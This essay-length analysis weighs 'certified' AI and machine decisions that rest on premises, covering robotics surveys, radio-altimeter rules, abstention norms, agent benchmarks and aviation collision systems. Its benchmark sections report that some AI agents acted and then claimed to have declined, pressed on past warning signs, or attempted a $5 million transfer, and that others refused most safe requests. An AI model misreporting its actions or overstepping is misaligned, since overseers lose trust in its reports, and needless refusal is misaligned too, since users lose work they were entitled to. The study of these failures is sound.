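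They then labelled each assumption by subject, using 14 labels they had developed by repeatedly comparing examples. An assumption could have several labels, so a time limit on image processing counts under both timing and perception. They checked that the labelling was consistent by going through 10 to 20 per cent of the material a second time. The 423 assumptions received 637 labels.

| Subject of the assumption | Share of labels |
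|---|---|
| The mathematical form of the model | 35.5% |
| How well the model fits the real machine | 14.3% |
| Neural networks | about 4% |
| Surroundings, people, faults and fixed tools such as simulators | 19.0% |
| Physical behaviour, limits of motors and brakes, starting states, timing | 18.7% |
| Sensing and perception | 8.5% |

Sensing and perception together received about 54 of the 637 labels, and neural networks about 25. Safety was the most common kind of guarantee, at 27 per cent of the guarantee labels. Yet perception made up a smaller share of the assumptions behind safety than of those behind claims about performance or whether a workable plan exists. Li and colleagues had expected the opposite, since missing an obstacle can obviously make a machine unsafe. They conclude that many analyses assume accurate sensors without stating the assumption.

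Few papers stated explicit assumptions about neural networks, and most treated a network as one more smooth function in the model. The assumptions that were stated mostly concerned properties fixed in training, such as a limit on how quickly the output can change when the input changes. If a guarantee that involves a network fails, readers may therefore be unable to tell whether the network was responsible. Many safety guarantees also held only for particular starting states, and papers often gave a fixed bound on uncertainty without the probability that the bound holds.

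One paper in the survey, on control with missing measurements, shows how precise a premise about sensing can be. Its guarantee requires that at most a fixed number of measurements are missing from any run of a given length. A robot could, for example, adopt the premise that at most two of any ten consecutive readings are missing. It could check this by counting the missing readings, which it couldn't do with a vaguer premise such as "the sensor works".

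Li and colleagues recommend that researchers state limits on noise, delay and lost data, and show how the guarantee changes when these limits are relaxed. For the robot in the corridor, for example, every extra 0.1 m of sensor error adds 0.1 m to the minimum reading that guarantees it can stop.

Li and colleagues acknowledge limits to their survey. They may have counted some assumptions about sensing under the broad label for a model's mathematical form. Their search favoured papers with explicit guarantees, so it probably includes too much modelling and too few deployed systems. Researchers may also have left assumptions out for lack of space, and engineers may handle them properly in practice. More importantly for this dispute, the survey counted the assumptions that researchers stated and didn't test whether they were true. It shows that published papers list the fewest premises where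 the sceptics would expect trouble, but it can't show how often the premises fail.

### Altimeters that stopped being reliable

A radio altimeter measures an aircraft's height above the ground with radio waves between 4.2 and 4.4 GHz. Pilots depend on it in poor visibility, and it feeds systems that warn of high ground and other aircraft. Aviation authorities certified many of the altimeters now in service for a radio environment that changed when wireless companies began to use nearby frequencies. *Airworthiness Directives; Transport and Commuter Category Airplanes* (2026), an order from the US Federal Aviation Administration, determines that altimeters can't be relied on if they experience interference from wireless broadband between 3.7 and 3.98 GHz. An altimeter's readings can therefore become doubtful without any change to the altimeter itself.

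The FAA issued directives about this danger in 2023, and some operators responded by fitting altimeters that tolerate signals up to 3.98 GHz. A July 2025 law then ordered the telecommunications regulator to auction part of the remaining gap between 3.98 and 4.2 GHz. The FAA's *Requirements for Interference-Tolerant Radio Altimeter Systems* (2026), a final rule signed on 24 July, therefore sets a new minimum standard, which specifies how much interference an altimeter must withstand at each frequency for aircraft at or below 500 feet.

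Airlines must comply by 30 December 2030, one day before the new wireless services may start. Most other aircraft with radio altimeters have until 31 October 2034, and the FAA may restrict how they use their old altimeters in the meantime. Operators who already upgraded for the lower frequencies must upgrade again if those altimeters don't meet the standard. NBAA's *Government-Industry Collaboration Key to Workable Radio Altimeter Mandate* (2026), a statement by the US trade association for business aviation, puts the number of altimeters to be replaced at about 58,500. Auction proceeds will pay for a rebate.

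The sceptics can point out that even a careful inspection of an altimeter would never have revealed the problem. The altimeter's premise failed because of decisions about another industry. The improved premise, that strong signals stay below 3.98 GHz, had held for only about three years when the FAA had to plan for it to stop being true.

But once people had identified the premise, engineers could state it as a number and test it. The authorities knew when it would fail, and they set the deadline for airlines one day earlier. Like a perception contract, the new standard divides responsibility between manufacturers, who have to build altimeters that tolerate a given level of interference, and the telecommunications regulator, which controls who may transmit.

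This is a favourable case, though, because wireless companies need a public licence before they transmit, which gave the aviation authorities years of warning. In 1960 nobody had connected the moonrise with the radar, even though a moonrise is easier to predict.

### Testing, monitoring and insuring a premise

Defenders of certified decisions reply that a premise can be managed once it is named. Someone can test it and monitor it for signs of failure, and the parties can set money aside for the damage. Defenders add that every other safeguard has premises too. Smith would agree, since he finds the same limits in human judgement.

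Tests are good evidence as long as conditions stay the same. But conditions can change years after the tests, as they did for the altimeters, so someone has to notice each change and repeat the tests.

Monitoring answers more of the objection, and Smith himself describes how it can work. In his example, a robot arm uses an internal picture of a wheel's position to pick the wheel up from a conveyor belt, and cameras and force sensors then show whether the picture was right. He says the machine needs adequate sensors, a way to assess what they report, the ability to revise its picture, and "the luxury of recovering from minor mistakes". An agent that emails a passport scan to the wrong address doesn't meet the last condition, because it can't undo the disclosure.

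Insurance covers only losses that money can repair, and only if the insurer can estimate how often they occur. Suppose a false premise about a payment costs €600. If the premise is false once in 1,000 payments, the expected loss is €0.60 per payment, and if it is false once in 20, the expected loss is €30. Without a record of failures, an insurer can't tell which rate is closer.

All three remedies work on listed premises, so they do little about a premise missing from the list. Smith mentions another false alarm, in which an operator had loaded a training tape of a simulated Soviet attack onto a computer. That computer happened to go into service when the main one developed a fault, and for some tense moments people mistook the simulation for a real attack. The premise that the data came from live sensors may well have seemed too obvious to write down.

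Designers can partly protect themselves by wording premises broadly. "Only missiles produce echoes like these" covers the moon, even if whoever wrote it never thought of the moon, and an engineer who had to defend that sentence might have looked for exceptions. But no set of trials can test every case such a broad premise covers. A narrow premise, such as "flocks of birds don't trigger the alarm", is easy to test but leaves out the moon. Designers can therefore find some of the gaps by writing premises down, but they can't show that none remain. Smith similarly concedes that trying to prove a program correct often uncovers bugs caused by an unclear model.

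A check that uses a separate source of information can help even when nobody knows which premise has failed. In 1960 the reasons for doubt were the political situation and the system's short history, and neither depended on the radar. The independent radio receiver in Kekatos and colleagues' drone experiment worked the same way. Such a check takes time, which is one reason Smith worried about computers that would make launch decisions in seconds.

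The reply is strong when the rules are clear, the system can recover from an error and there is time to review the decision, as with a budget limit on refundable bookings. It is much weaker when an action is irreversible and its surroundings are new, because a single missing premise may then be enough to cause harm.

### A record of failed premises

Both sides argue mostly from individual cases. *Limiting Program Verification* (Ladkin, 1996), a response to Smith, points to a large collection of computer failures that Peter Neumann has compiled since 1985. Some have mundane causes, some come from human carelessness, and some are so subtle that only experience revealed them. Such a collection shows that premises fail and in what ways, but nobody can use it to calculate how often a premise fails in use, because it contains only failures.

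To settle the question, operators would have to record every certified decision with its premises and the source of each one. Auditors would then check a random sample against the facts, including decisions that turned out well. If they checked only decisions that turned out badly, they would miss every false premise that a safety margin had made harmless, as when the robot stopped 10 cm short of the wall. If they checked 3,000 randomly chosen decisions and found no false premise, they could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one decision in 1,000 rests on one.

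The operators would also have to fix the list of premises in advance and state, for each one, what observation would show it to be false. Otherwise, the defenders could always claim after a failure that the failed premise had been on the list. Fidelity, for example, is broad enough to cover the hidden fee, the moon and the training tape. Under the theorem by Ciliberto and colleagues, any harm means that at least one of their seven premises was false, so finding a false premise after an accident does not show whether the list was useful.

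For each failure, investigators would then record whether the specific premise that failed was on the list and whether anyone detected the failure before it did harm. The defenders would be largely right if most of the failed premises were listed and monitors caught the failures in time, and the sceptics would be largely right if most of the harm came from unlisted premises. Listed premises that failed unnoticed would point to poor monitoring, which engineers can improve.

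The results would probably differ between payments, corridors and runways, so each would need its own figures. The record would also have to cover many years and include the age of each certificate. An audit of the altimeters in their first years of service would have found nothing wrong with the premise about neighbouring frequencies.

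## What abstaining costs

An audit of certified decisions would show how often their premises are false, but not which useful actions a system refused in order to keep that figure low. A refused booking leaves the family without a room whether or not the agent's doubts were justified. Any comparison of gates must therefore weigh refusals against errors.

C. K. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) gives a rule for when a program that recognises patterns, such as printed characters, should abstain. The program has a *reject option*, which lets it leave a character to a person instead of naming it. Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of t, between 0 and 1. If the program's best answer is wrong with probability p, answering has an expected loss of p, so the program should answer if p is below t and reject if p is above t. An agent that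 doubts a premise faces the same choice. If acting on a false premise is ten times as bad as refusing, t is 0.1, and the agent should act only if the probability that the premise is false is below 10 per cent.

### Error against proceed rate

Suppose an agent receives 1,000 requests in five groups of 200, and can tell which group each belongs to. The premises are false for 1, 3, 8, 20 and 45 per cent of the requests in the five groups, respectively. The agent can act on the safest group only, on the safest two, and so on.

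| Groups the agent acts on | Proceed rate | Bad actions | Bad actions per 100 actions | Total cost if t = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safest one | 20% | 2 | 1 | 82 |
| Safest two | 40% | 8 | 2 | 68 |
| Safest three | 60% | 24 | 4 | 64 |
| Safest four | 80% | 64 | 8 | 84 |
| All five | 100% | 154 | 15.4 | 154 |

A graph of the error rate against the proceed rate shows every trade-off available to this agent, and the penalty for a refusal, t, determines which one is best. At t = 0.1, the total penalty is lowest when the agent acts on three groups. Acting on the fourth as well would add 200 actions, of which 40, or one in five, would be bad, so it would lower the total only if t were above 0.2.

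The shape of the curve depends on how well the agent can tell true premises from false ones. If it couldn't tell them apart at all, 15.4 per cent of the premises in every group would be false, and refusing 400 requests would not change the error rate.

### The same gate when bad premises are rare

The table shows how a gate would handle 10,000 requests if it blocked 90 per cent of actions with a false premise and wrongly blocked 10 per cent of the others.

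| Share of false premises | Bad actions blocked | Bad actions passed | Good actions blocked | Share of refusals that were justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 500 | 500 | 90% |
| 10% | 900 | 100 | 900 | 50% |
| 1% | 90 | 10 | 990 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 1 | 999 | 1% |

In the first row, nine in ten refusals are justified. In the last row, the same gate blocks 111 good actions for every bad one it stops.

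Suppose again that a bad action causes ten times as much loss as a refusal, with each refusal counted as 1. With 10 per cent of premises false, the gate reduces the total loss from 10,000 to 2,800. With 1 per cent false, it raises the total from 1,000 to 1,180, so the owner would do better without it. The gate breaks even when about 1.2 per cent of premises are false.

Test designers usually include many bad premises, as in the main test of AMV-Guard, because they would otherwise need a huge number of cases. Such a test can measure the two rates, 90 and 10 per cent in this example, but somebody still has to find out how common bad premises are where the gate will be used.

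### No certificate, no verdict

Some people object to assigning any penalty to refusals when the stakes are high. Jülich (2026), in *Upholding Epistemic Agency*, proposes that in matters such as health, liberty or public debate, an AI system may assert or deny a claim only if it can show a certificate that others can inspect and challenge. Otherwise it must answer "undetermined". Jülich calls this the *Brouwerian assertibility constraint*, after the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, who held that a mathematical statement is true only once somebody has proved it. Brouwer would not accept that the digit 7 either does or doesn't appear infinitely often in the decimals of π, because nobody can prove either.

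Jülich's main example is a fictional minister accused of leasing oil reserves for bribes. A chatbot computes a score for how well the public record supports the accusation, and may assert it if the score is at least 0.7. The chatbot can't certify an exact score, only an interval that contains it. After the first press reports, the interval runs from 0.42 to 0.81, which includes values on both sides of 0.7, so the chatbot answers "undetermined". An ordinary chatbot might have computed 0.73 and replied that the accusation was probably true. A congressional inquiry then finds evidence of payments, the interval becomes 0.76 to 0.84, and the chatbot may assert the claim. If the inquiry had cleared the minister and the interval had become 0.12 to 0.29, the chatbot could have denied it.

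Every "undetermined" answer comes with a reason, so the user learns what kind of evidence would change it. The public evidence may be too weak, the sources may be unverifiable or outside the system's declared scope, the interval may be too wide, or the program may have run out of computing time.

A designer can adjust Chow's t, but Jülich argues that "undetermined" is not adjustable in this way. If a system answered yes or no to every question in its scope, always with a sound certificate, anyone could settle any of these questions by running the system and checking the certificate. For many questions no such procedure exists, so a system that always answers must sometimes answer without a sound certificate.

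The best argument for this norm is that it gives the people affected by a verdict something they can challenge. A minister can challenge a document or a witness, but would struggle to know how to challenge a score of 0.73. The norm also doesn't require anyone to estimate how often premises are false, which is difficult in a new setting. And the company that runs the chatbot doesn't have to put a figure on the harm of a false accusation. It would be tempted to set that figure too low, because somebody else suffers the harm.

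Some of the trade-off remains, though. Somebody has to choose the level of 0.7, and a level of 0.4 would have allowed the chatbot to make the accusation at the first interval. Jülich also accepts conformal prediction sets as a basis for certificates, and choosing a higher coverage for them generally leaves more questions undetermined. The norm moves these choices out of the running system and into a declared contract, which makes it easier to hold somebody responsible. Domain authorities or regulated policy would set the contract's evidential standards. Jülich warns that a vendor could still manipulate the abstention rate by narrowing the scope or cutting the computing budget, and wants outsiders to be able to audit these settings.

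### Refusal at a price

Jülich's rule governs what a system asserts, and a chatbot that answers "undetermined" leaves the minister's case unchanged. But when an agent refuses to act, the family may miss its visa deadline. The best argument for weighing the harm of refusing against the harm of error starts from such losses. The rule "no certificate, no action" in effect assumes that refusals never do more harm than errors. Weighing the two also lets the standard of evidence depend on the stakes, as with the remembered shipping address.

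In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) apply this reasoning to a guard, a separate model that judges whether the user has approved an action. A stricter guard lets fewer unauthorised actions through but also rejects more genuine approvals. They want strictness to depend on each deployment's risks, the burden on users and the law.

They also show that many evaluations already penalize refusal too heavily relative to error. If a benchmark counts only completed tasks, a refusal and a disaster both score zero. They cite a finding that graders for web agents gave the same zero to an agent that abstained and to one that leaked a user's credit card details. In Chow's terms, t is then 1, and an agent maximizes its score by always acting.

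The two norms agree more as the potential harm grows. If a bad action does 1,000 times as much harm as a refusal, the agent may act only if the probability that the premise is false is below 0.1 per cent. Establishing that takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, as in the audit of certified decisions, under the conditions in which the agent will work. Nobody has such data for a new or rare action, so a careful person who weighs the two harms would also refuse to act without better grounds. The norms differ most over frequent actions of moderate importance, such as refundable bookings. Weighing the harms seems the better guide for these actions, because people can collect the necessary data and the unnecessary refusals add up.

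### How 17 models handled 263 pairs of tasks

Either norm is easier to apply if the agent can recognise when to stop. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this ability with pairs of tasks. The agent should act in one task but not in the other, which differs only by a change to the user's instruction, the data or the tools that makes acting wrong. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that decides at random scores at most 25 per cent.

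The 263 pairs run in 42 simulated environments with 541 tools in total. In 131 pairs the user wants the agent to change something, and in the other 132 the user wants only a report. A program checks the log for actions that the agent should not have taken, and a language model judges whether the agent declines or asks for clarification in its final message. The model's judgment differed from that of the majority of three human annotators on four of 200 sampled responses.

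| What makes acting wrong | Example | Both halves correct, average of 17 models | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing detail | "Send the patient's record", without saying which patient | 51% | 69% |
| Ambiguous instruction | "Clean up my Gmail" | 39% | 53% |
| Contradictory instructions | Book a flight to Paris that departs from Paris | 33% | 69% |
| High stakes, with no sign that the user has considered them | Post the user's salary to a company channel | 36% | 53% |
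| Missing capability | Convert a file to a format that the tools can't write | 67% | 97% |
| Tool failure | The only tool for a necessary step keeps returning errors | 56% | 76% |
| Conflicting evidence | The user says the meeting is at 2 p.m., the calendar says 3 p.m. | 28% | 40% |
| Danger discovered on the way | Files in a temporary folder are marked "do not delete" | 55% | 74% |

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest overall score, 59.5 per cent, statistically tied with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4. The average was 45.7 per cent, and OpenAI's GPT-4o came last with 33.0. The test covered models available by May 2026, so later ones may do better. Each model tried each task once, so the scores have a margin of error of about 5.5 points either way. Liu and colleagues have no figures for people on the same tasks, and some careful human assistants might archive old emails without asking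 what "clean up" means, so it is hard to know how high a score is realistic.

The two leading models reached the same score in different ways. Gemini carried out 90.5 per cent of the tasks it should have and abstained correctly in 65.4 per cent of the others. For Opus, the figures were 76.5 and 79.0 per cent. Half of the test's tasks call for abstention. In an office where only one request in 100 does, Opus would abstain correctly about 14 more times than Gemini in every 10,000 requests, but would fail about 1,390 more of the tasks it should carry out. Opus would be the better choice only if a failure to abstain did about 100 times as much harm as a failed task.

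Conflicting evidence was the hardest trigger, even though Liu and colleagues scored it leniently, accepting it as enough to point out the conflict if the user wanted only a report. This is bad for certified decisions because a conflict between two sources may be the only visible sign that a premise is false. Checking the data again would often not have helped, because in 74 per cent of the cases where an agent mishandled tool failure, conflicting evidence or newly discovered danger, it had already received the warning sign in a tool's reply and carried on.

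Tool failure was easier to handle, perhaps because an error message is hard to miss, but the models varied widely. In pairs where the model had completed the version with a working tool, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 always declined the version with a failed tool, while Gemini 3.1 Pro declined it 60 per cent of the time and DeepSeek V3.2 31 per cent.

### Acting first and declining afterwards

The agents abstained properly in 59.9 per cent of the runs where they should have abstained. In 17.8 per cent they took no harmful action but never said that they were declining, which counted as a failure. In 19.7 per cent they went ahead. In the other 2.6 per cent, or 115 runs, they acted and then claimed to have declined. For example, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking contradicted each other.

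Some agents acted first and declined afterwards, so a reader who saw only the final message would think they had properly refused. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 did this most often, in 10.1 and 8.6 per cent of runs where the task involved changing something and the agent should have abstained. In another case, three models tried to transfer $5 million, and the transfer failed only because the simulated account didn't contain enough money.

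The stakes also made little difference to how often the agents abstained correctly. They did so in 58.5 per cent of cases where acting would have changed something and 61.8 per cent of cases where the user wanted only a report. An agent that weighed refusals against harm should have been more careful in the first group, so on their own these models followed neither norm.

Models that did better on ordinary tasks were not reliably better at judging when to stop. GPT-5.5 carried out 87 per cent of the tasks it should have, up from 75 per cent for GPT-5, but its rate of correct abstention fell from 70 per cent to 61 per cent. DeepSeek's newer model was also better than the older one at carrying out tasks but worse at abstaining. The Claude and Gemini families improved mainly by abstaining better. Within a model, success at completing the proper task in a pair was almost unrelated to success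 at declining the altered one, with an average correlation of −0.10. On 16 pairs, at least 16 of the 17 models completed the proper task and at most one declined the altered one.

Liu and colleagues conclude that training agents to complete more tasks will not by itself teach them to abstain. Their evidence supports this, but they measure ability only by whether agents make the right tool calls or give the requested report in the same test. The oldest commercial model has the lowest overall score, so broader ability may still help.

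### Three conditions for stopping

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian propose taking part of the decision away from the agent. A program between the agent and its tools stops a call if it finds any of three gaps. In a *specification gap*, a detail the tool requires is missing, as when a user says "give Sarah a bonus" without an amount or a reason. In a *verification gap*, nobody has confirmed a fact the action depends on. In an *authority gap*, the action is binding or has a large impact, and the user has not approved that particular action. The company's policy, not the model, determines which actions need approval.

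When the program abstains, it asks for the missing detail, makes one limited check, or hands the task to a person with an account of what is missing. This shortens the delay, because a user can answer "how much?" in seconds, while a vague refusal may take much longer to sort out.

A test of the idea used 144 simulated requests about personnel records and computer servers. Of these, 120 are hazardous, and the agent should stop. The other 24 are safe because the user has supplied whatever was missing. Seven models handled the requests first without any policy on abstaining, then with written instructions to abstain, and then with the checkpoint program. The table shows results for four of the models. The first figure in each cell is the share of hazardous requests that the agent or the program stopped, and the second is the share of safe requests that the agent completed.

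| Model | No policy | Written instructions | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% / 79% | 83% / 4% | 90% / 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69% / 25% | 76% / 4% | 91% / 75% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% / 92% | 63% / 83% | 88% / 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% / 46% | 82% / 63% | 91% / 92% |

Written instructions had unpredictable effects. With them, GPT-4o stopped many more hazardous requests but completed only one of the 24 safe ones, because it kept asking for confirmation that the user had already given. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better on both kinds of request with the same instructions. With the checkpoint, all seven models stopped between 87.5 and 91 per cent of hazardous requests. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian think that in most of the remaining cases the agent declined without calling a tool, so the checkpoint never ran. If so, some of these requests did no harm either.

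The figures for safe requests are much less certain. A score of 75 per cent is 18 out of 24, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 53 to 90 per cent. A program that can only block calls can't make an agent complete more of them, so the improvement for Claude Sonnet needs another explanation. The three conditions used different system prompts, which may account for part of it.

For Llama, the checkpoint involves a trade-off. In the test, where five sixths of the requests were hazardous, it stopped 44 more hazardous requests and lost four safe ones. If one request in 100 were hazardous, then among 10,000 requests it would stop about 37 more hazardous ones and lose 1,650 safe ones, or about 45 safe requests for each additional hazardous one stopped.

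### Inside the agent or outside it

Together, the two studies support enforcing conditions outside the agent wherever a program can test them, especially for irreversible actions. A program can detect a missing field or approval every time, whatever the agent has read or inferred. It also blocks the call before anything happens, which prevents an agent from acting first and declining afterwards, as long as the relevant condition is on the program's list.

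Liu and colleagues match the three gaps to only five of their eight triggers, which leaves out contradictory instructions, missing capabilities and dangers that the agent discovers while it works. Even the match with conflicting evidence is only partial. The checkpoint tries to confirm a fact by querying the system up to five times, half a second apart, but five identical answers from a calendar won't reveal that an email gives a different time. Some model has to compare the calendar with the email to notice the conflict.

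The approval check already depends on a model's judgement. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian argue that the guard should see only the user's latest message, so that planted text elsewhere can't influence it, but in their test the guard received the whole conversation. Somebody also has to write a policy for every tool. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian consider this manageable for a fixed set of tools but a governance problem for a company with hundreds.

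A gate that enforces rules from outside the agent can't make the agent refuse less. Claude Sonnet completed only a quarter of the safe requests even without an instruction to be careful, a problem that calls for better training or prompts. Designers therefore have to measure the agent's refusals separately from the gate's.

### Measuring the price of a refusal

These tests can't settle the dispute between the two norms, because the answer depends on how often premises are false in ordinary use and on what happens after a refusal. To estimate how often premises are false, a company would have to extend its random audit to refused requests. If about 1 per cent of premises are false, the audit would need roughly 9,500 requests to estimate that share to within 0.2 percentage points.

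Testing whether refusals were justified requires a separate experiment. For reversible actions, the company can let a random sample of refused requests go ahead and count how many cause harm. For irreversible actions, people would have to investigate the premise instead. The company should also record how long each refusal delayed the user and whether users began to approve requests without reading them, much as pilots may switch off a system that too often activates when it isn't needed.

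A program can then apply both rules to the same requests and record what each would have decided, without letting either block anything. The rules should be compared at equal proceed rates, separately for reversible and irreversible actions. If the certificate rule lets through fewer bad actions, it is worth its extra effort. If the two do equally well on refundable bookings but the priced rule underestimates the danger of sending passports, its probabilities are unreliable where mistakes matter most, and those actions should require a certificate.

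## What field use and field tests show

Most of the evidence so far comes from simulators or from test cases that researchers wrote themselves. Aviation can add evidence from real use, because some aircraft safety systems have warned or overruled pilots for many years, and investigators publish detailed reports after fatal accidents. Much like the robot in the corridor, the systems below calculate whether there is still room to escape, starting from premises supplied by sensors and stored records, although none of them checks a formal proof in flight.

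### Pulling a fighter jet out of a dive

In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 fighter jet passed out over Arizona while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. Hobbs and colleagues describe how the jet then dived from over 17,000 ft to under 8,000 ft in less than ten seconds. A recorded voice in the cockpit said "pull up", and the instructor, watching from another aircraft, shouted over the radio three times. The jet's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 ft above the ground.

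The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) developed Auto GCAS with Lockheed Martin. The system takes the aircraft's position from GPS, looks up the surrounding ground in a digital terrain database and predicts where the aircraft is heading. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system starts a recovery at the last instant. This is the switching rule of runtime assurance, with the pilot as the main controller. The system works only if the GPS position is right, the database matches the real ground, and the aircraft can pull up as sharply as predicted. A radio mast built after the last survey, for example, could be missing from the database.

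*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* ranks preventing nuisance activations above recovering the aircraft. Fighter pilots often dive or fly low on purpose, and they can override a system that keeps interrupting them, as Defence Blog reports. Waiting until the last instant prevents most nuisance activations, because a pilot who is awake and can see the ground will usually have pulled up by then. But it also leaves little margin: the Arizona jet was losing more than 900 ft per second and would have hit the ground if the recovery had started about three seconds later.

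The latest official count, in AFRL's undated *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, is 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved by the system since September 2014. An earlier AFRL article counted 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, with the most recent confirmed save in July 2020. The system was flying on more than 600 F-16s around that time.

These numbers look plausible. According to AFRL, mid-air collisions used to destroy about one F-16 a year and made up about 24 per cent of losses, while ground collisions made up roughly half. That suggests about two ground collisions a year. Ten saves in just under six years is 1.7 a year, about what one would expect if Auto GCAS prevented most ground collisions. This is only a rough check, because the older figures cover all F-16s and the system flew on only some of them.

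AFRL also states that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of F-16 deaths from ground collisions. AFRL's case rests on flight tests and operational use, not a mathematical proof. To confirm the 98 per cent figure from operational use, AFRL would have to compare the number of saves with the number of ground collisions involving equipped aircraft, including those in which the pilot had overridden the system. A count of saves also does not measure how often the system intervened unnecessarily.

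A working method can stay out of service because one source of premises is missing. AFRL has built a related system that also prevents mid-air collisions, and it passed flight tests in 2017. The system can get terrain data from a stored database because the ground doesn't move, but it has to receive another fighter's position by radio, quickly and in encrypted form. The data link used in the tests couldn't go into service for technical and logistical reasons, and AFRL described the lack of a usable link as the only gap preventing use.

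### From fighters to light aircraft

Private pilots also fly working aircraft into the ground, and the FAA has sponsored two studies of whether a similar system could help them. Both studies used a version that NASA developed.

Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System*, measured protection and nuisance separately. To measure protection, they connected the system to an autopilot that could fly the recovery, and simulated more than 60,000 conditions. The system prevented the collision in 98.5 per cent of them, leaving roughly 900 simulated crashes.

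Hook and colleagues used recorded position data from more than 8,000 real flights, over 3,000 hours in all, to calculate when the ground-collision avoidance system would have intervened. It would have intervened unnecessarily on more than 30 per cent of the flights, mostly near airports. A landing looks like a ground collision until the last moment, so the designers suppress the system around runways. But the suppression sometimes failed, and the system would also have interrupted pilots who were practising emergency landings or touching down briefly before taking off again. Some of the false activations came from wrong heights in the recorded data, so the rate in a real cockpit might be lower. Hook and colleagues conclude that this version needs more tuning.

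LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System*, came to a more favourable view after real flights, describing the nuisance as low. They connected the NASA system to a commercially available autopilot and autothrottle and made 53 flights totalling 61.3 hours, which included cruising, flying 500 ft above the ground and flying near airports.

At a rate of 30 per cent, about 16 of those 53 flights would have had an unnecessary activation. Flight length doesn't explain the difference, because the test flights averaged about 69 minutes and the recorded flights about 22, so the test flights had more time for something to go wrong. The two teams may have used differently tuned versions. Test crews also fly planned manoeuvres, while the recorded flights include whatever students and private owners did. The recorded flights are therefore better evidence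 of how often the system would interrupt an owner's ordinary flying, even though no aircraft in that study carried it. For whether the equipment works together in the air, the test flights are better evidence.

### The collision near Washington

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an airliner about to land at Reagan National Airport near Washington collided with a US Army helicopter over the Potomac River, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (NTSB, 2026) is the US National Transportation Safety Board's final report on the accident.

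The airliner carried TCAS II, a collision avoidance system that many commercial aircraft in the United States have had to carry since 1993. TCAS sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft and uses the replies to estimate their distance, direction and altitude. It issues two kinds of alert. A *traffic advisory* is a prompt to look for another aircraft, and pilots must not manoeuvre on that basis alone. A *resolution advisory* is an instruction to climb, descend or level off, and pilots train to obey it at once.

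*Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Wagner, 2026), a presentation of the NTSB's findings on the aircraft's systems, concludes that TCAS "worked as designed". TCAS stops issuing resolution advisories when an aircraft descends below 900 ft, to avoid nuisance activations near the ground. The airliner was at about 450 ft when its crew received a traffic advisory, 19.2 seconds before the collision. The helicopter was then about 1.05 nautical miles away. The captain was turning to line up with the runway, and the first officer had to monitor both the approach and another aircraft about to take off. The crew pulled back on the controls about one second before impact.

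The 900 ft limit dates from a time when aircraft waiting on the ground could trigger resolution advisories in aircraft about to land. The designers had set a reasonable balance between missed detections and false alarms. Newer transponders can report whether an aircraft is on the ground, which largely removes one of the reasons for the limit, and a lower limit could still avoid these nuisance advisories. The NTSB notes that nobody adjusted it.

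The NTSB found that the accident happened mainly because the FAA placed a helicopter route close to a runway approach and failed to act on the known risk, and because air traffic control relied too heavily on pilots seeing and avoiding each other. It listed the limits of the alerting systems as a contributing factor, so the missing order did not cause the accident by itself.

In simulations, ACAS Xa, the planned successor to TCAS for airliners, would have given the crew a traffic advisory 8 seconds earlier. It would not have ordered a manoeuvre either, because it currently has the same altitude limits as TCAS. When the investigators lowered ACAS Xa's limit to 300 ft, the risk of a near collision fell by more than 90 per cent. Giving the helicopter an early version of its own collision-avoidance system reduced the risk by more than half, without any change to the airliner's TCAS.

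Wagner gives no matching figure for the extra nuisance activations that a lower limit would cause. These activations could be dangerous, since an unnecessary order to climb at 400 ft disrupts a landing and may send the aircraft towards other traffic. The NTSB therefore recommends that the FAA evaluate lower limits and require them only if they prove safe.

### An altimeter within its tolerances

The helicopter was also flying too high. Its route had a maximum altitude of 200 ft near the airport, and the crew believed they were below that limit. They were relying on a barometric altimeter, which works out altitude from air pressure. The NTSB concludes that the altimeter probably read about 100 ft too low.

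The NTSB found no fault in the altimeter, although *Fatal Discrepancy* (Brotak, 2026) calls it "faulty". Investigators found no unusual wear, and three other helicopters of the same battalion showed the same 100 ft discrepancy. An altimeter is allowed some error when it leaves the factory and more in use, and the airflow around the helicopter and its rotor adds further error. Each error can stay within its permitted range while the total exceeds 100 ft. The distinction between such errors and a fault matters because a mechanic can find and replace a faulty altimeter, but this one would have passed inspection. Crews usually check the altimeter against the airfield's known height, but the main rotor isn't turning then, so the check can't reveal the error from airflow.

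Nobody could have certified the 200 ft limit on these premises. Suppose the altimeter reads 100 ft too low. Army standards also allow a pilot to stray up to 100 ft from the intended altitude. To be sure of staying at or below 200 ft, the crew would have to aim for an altimeter reading of

200 − 100 − 100 = 0 ft,

although Army procedures require at least 100 ft above the ground. A crew that aimed for 200 ft could be at 400 ft with everything and everyone within the rules. The NTSB writes that considering these tolerances when the route was designed might have revealed the problem. In August 2025, the Army told pilots of helicopters fitted with external stores supports to stay 50 ft below any maximum altitude, which is only half of the error that the NTSB considers likely on the accident flight.

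Evidence that the premise was false already existed. The NTSB analysed 523 helicopter flights along this part of the route between January 2024 and January 2025, and 260 of them exceeded the altitude limit at some point. The authorities had position data but no effective way to share and analyse them.

Another premise, that the helicopter's transponder was broadcasting its GPS position to other aircraft, had failed unnoticed for much longer. The NTSB found no sign that the transponder had ever done so since its installation in April 2023, probably because its settings were wrong. A check after the installation had missed the problem.

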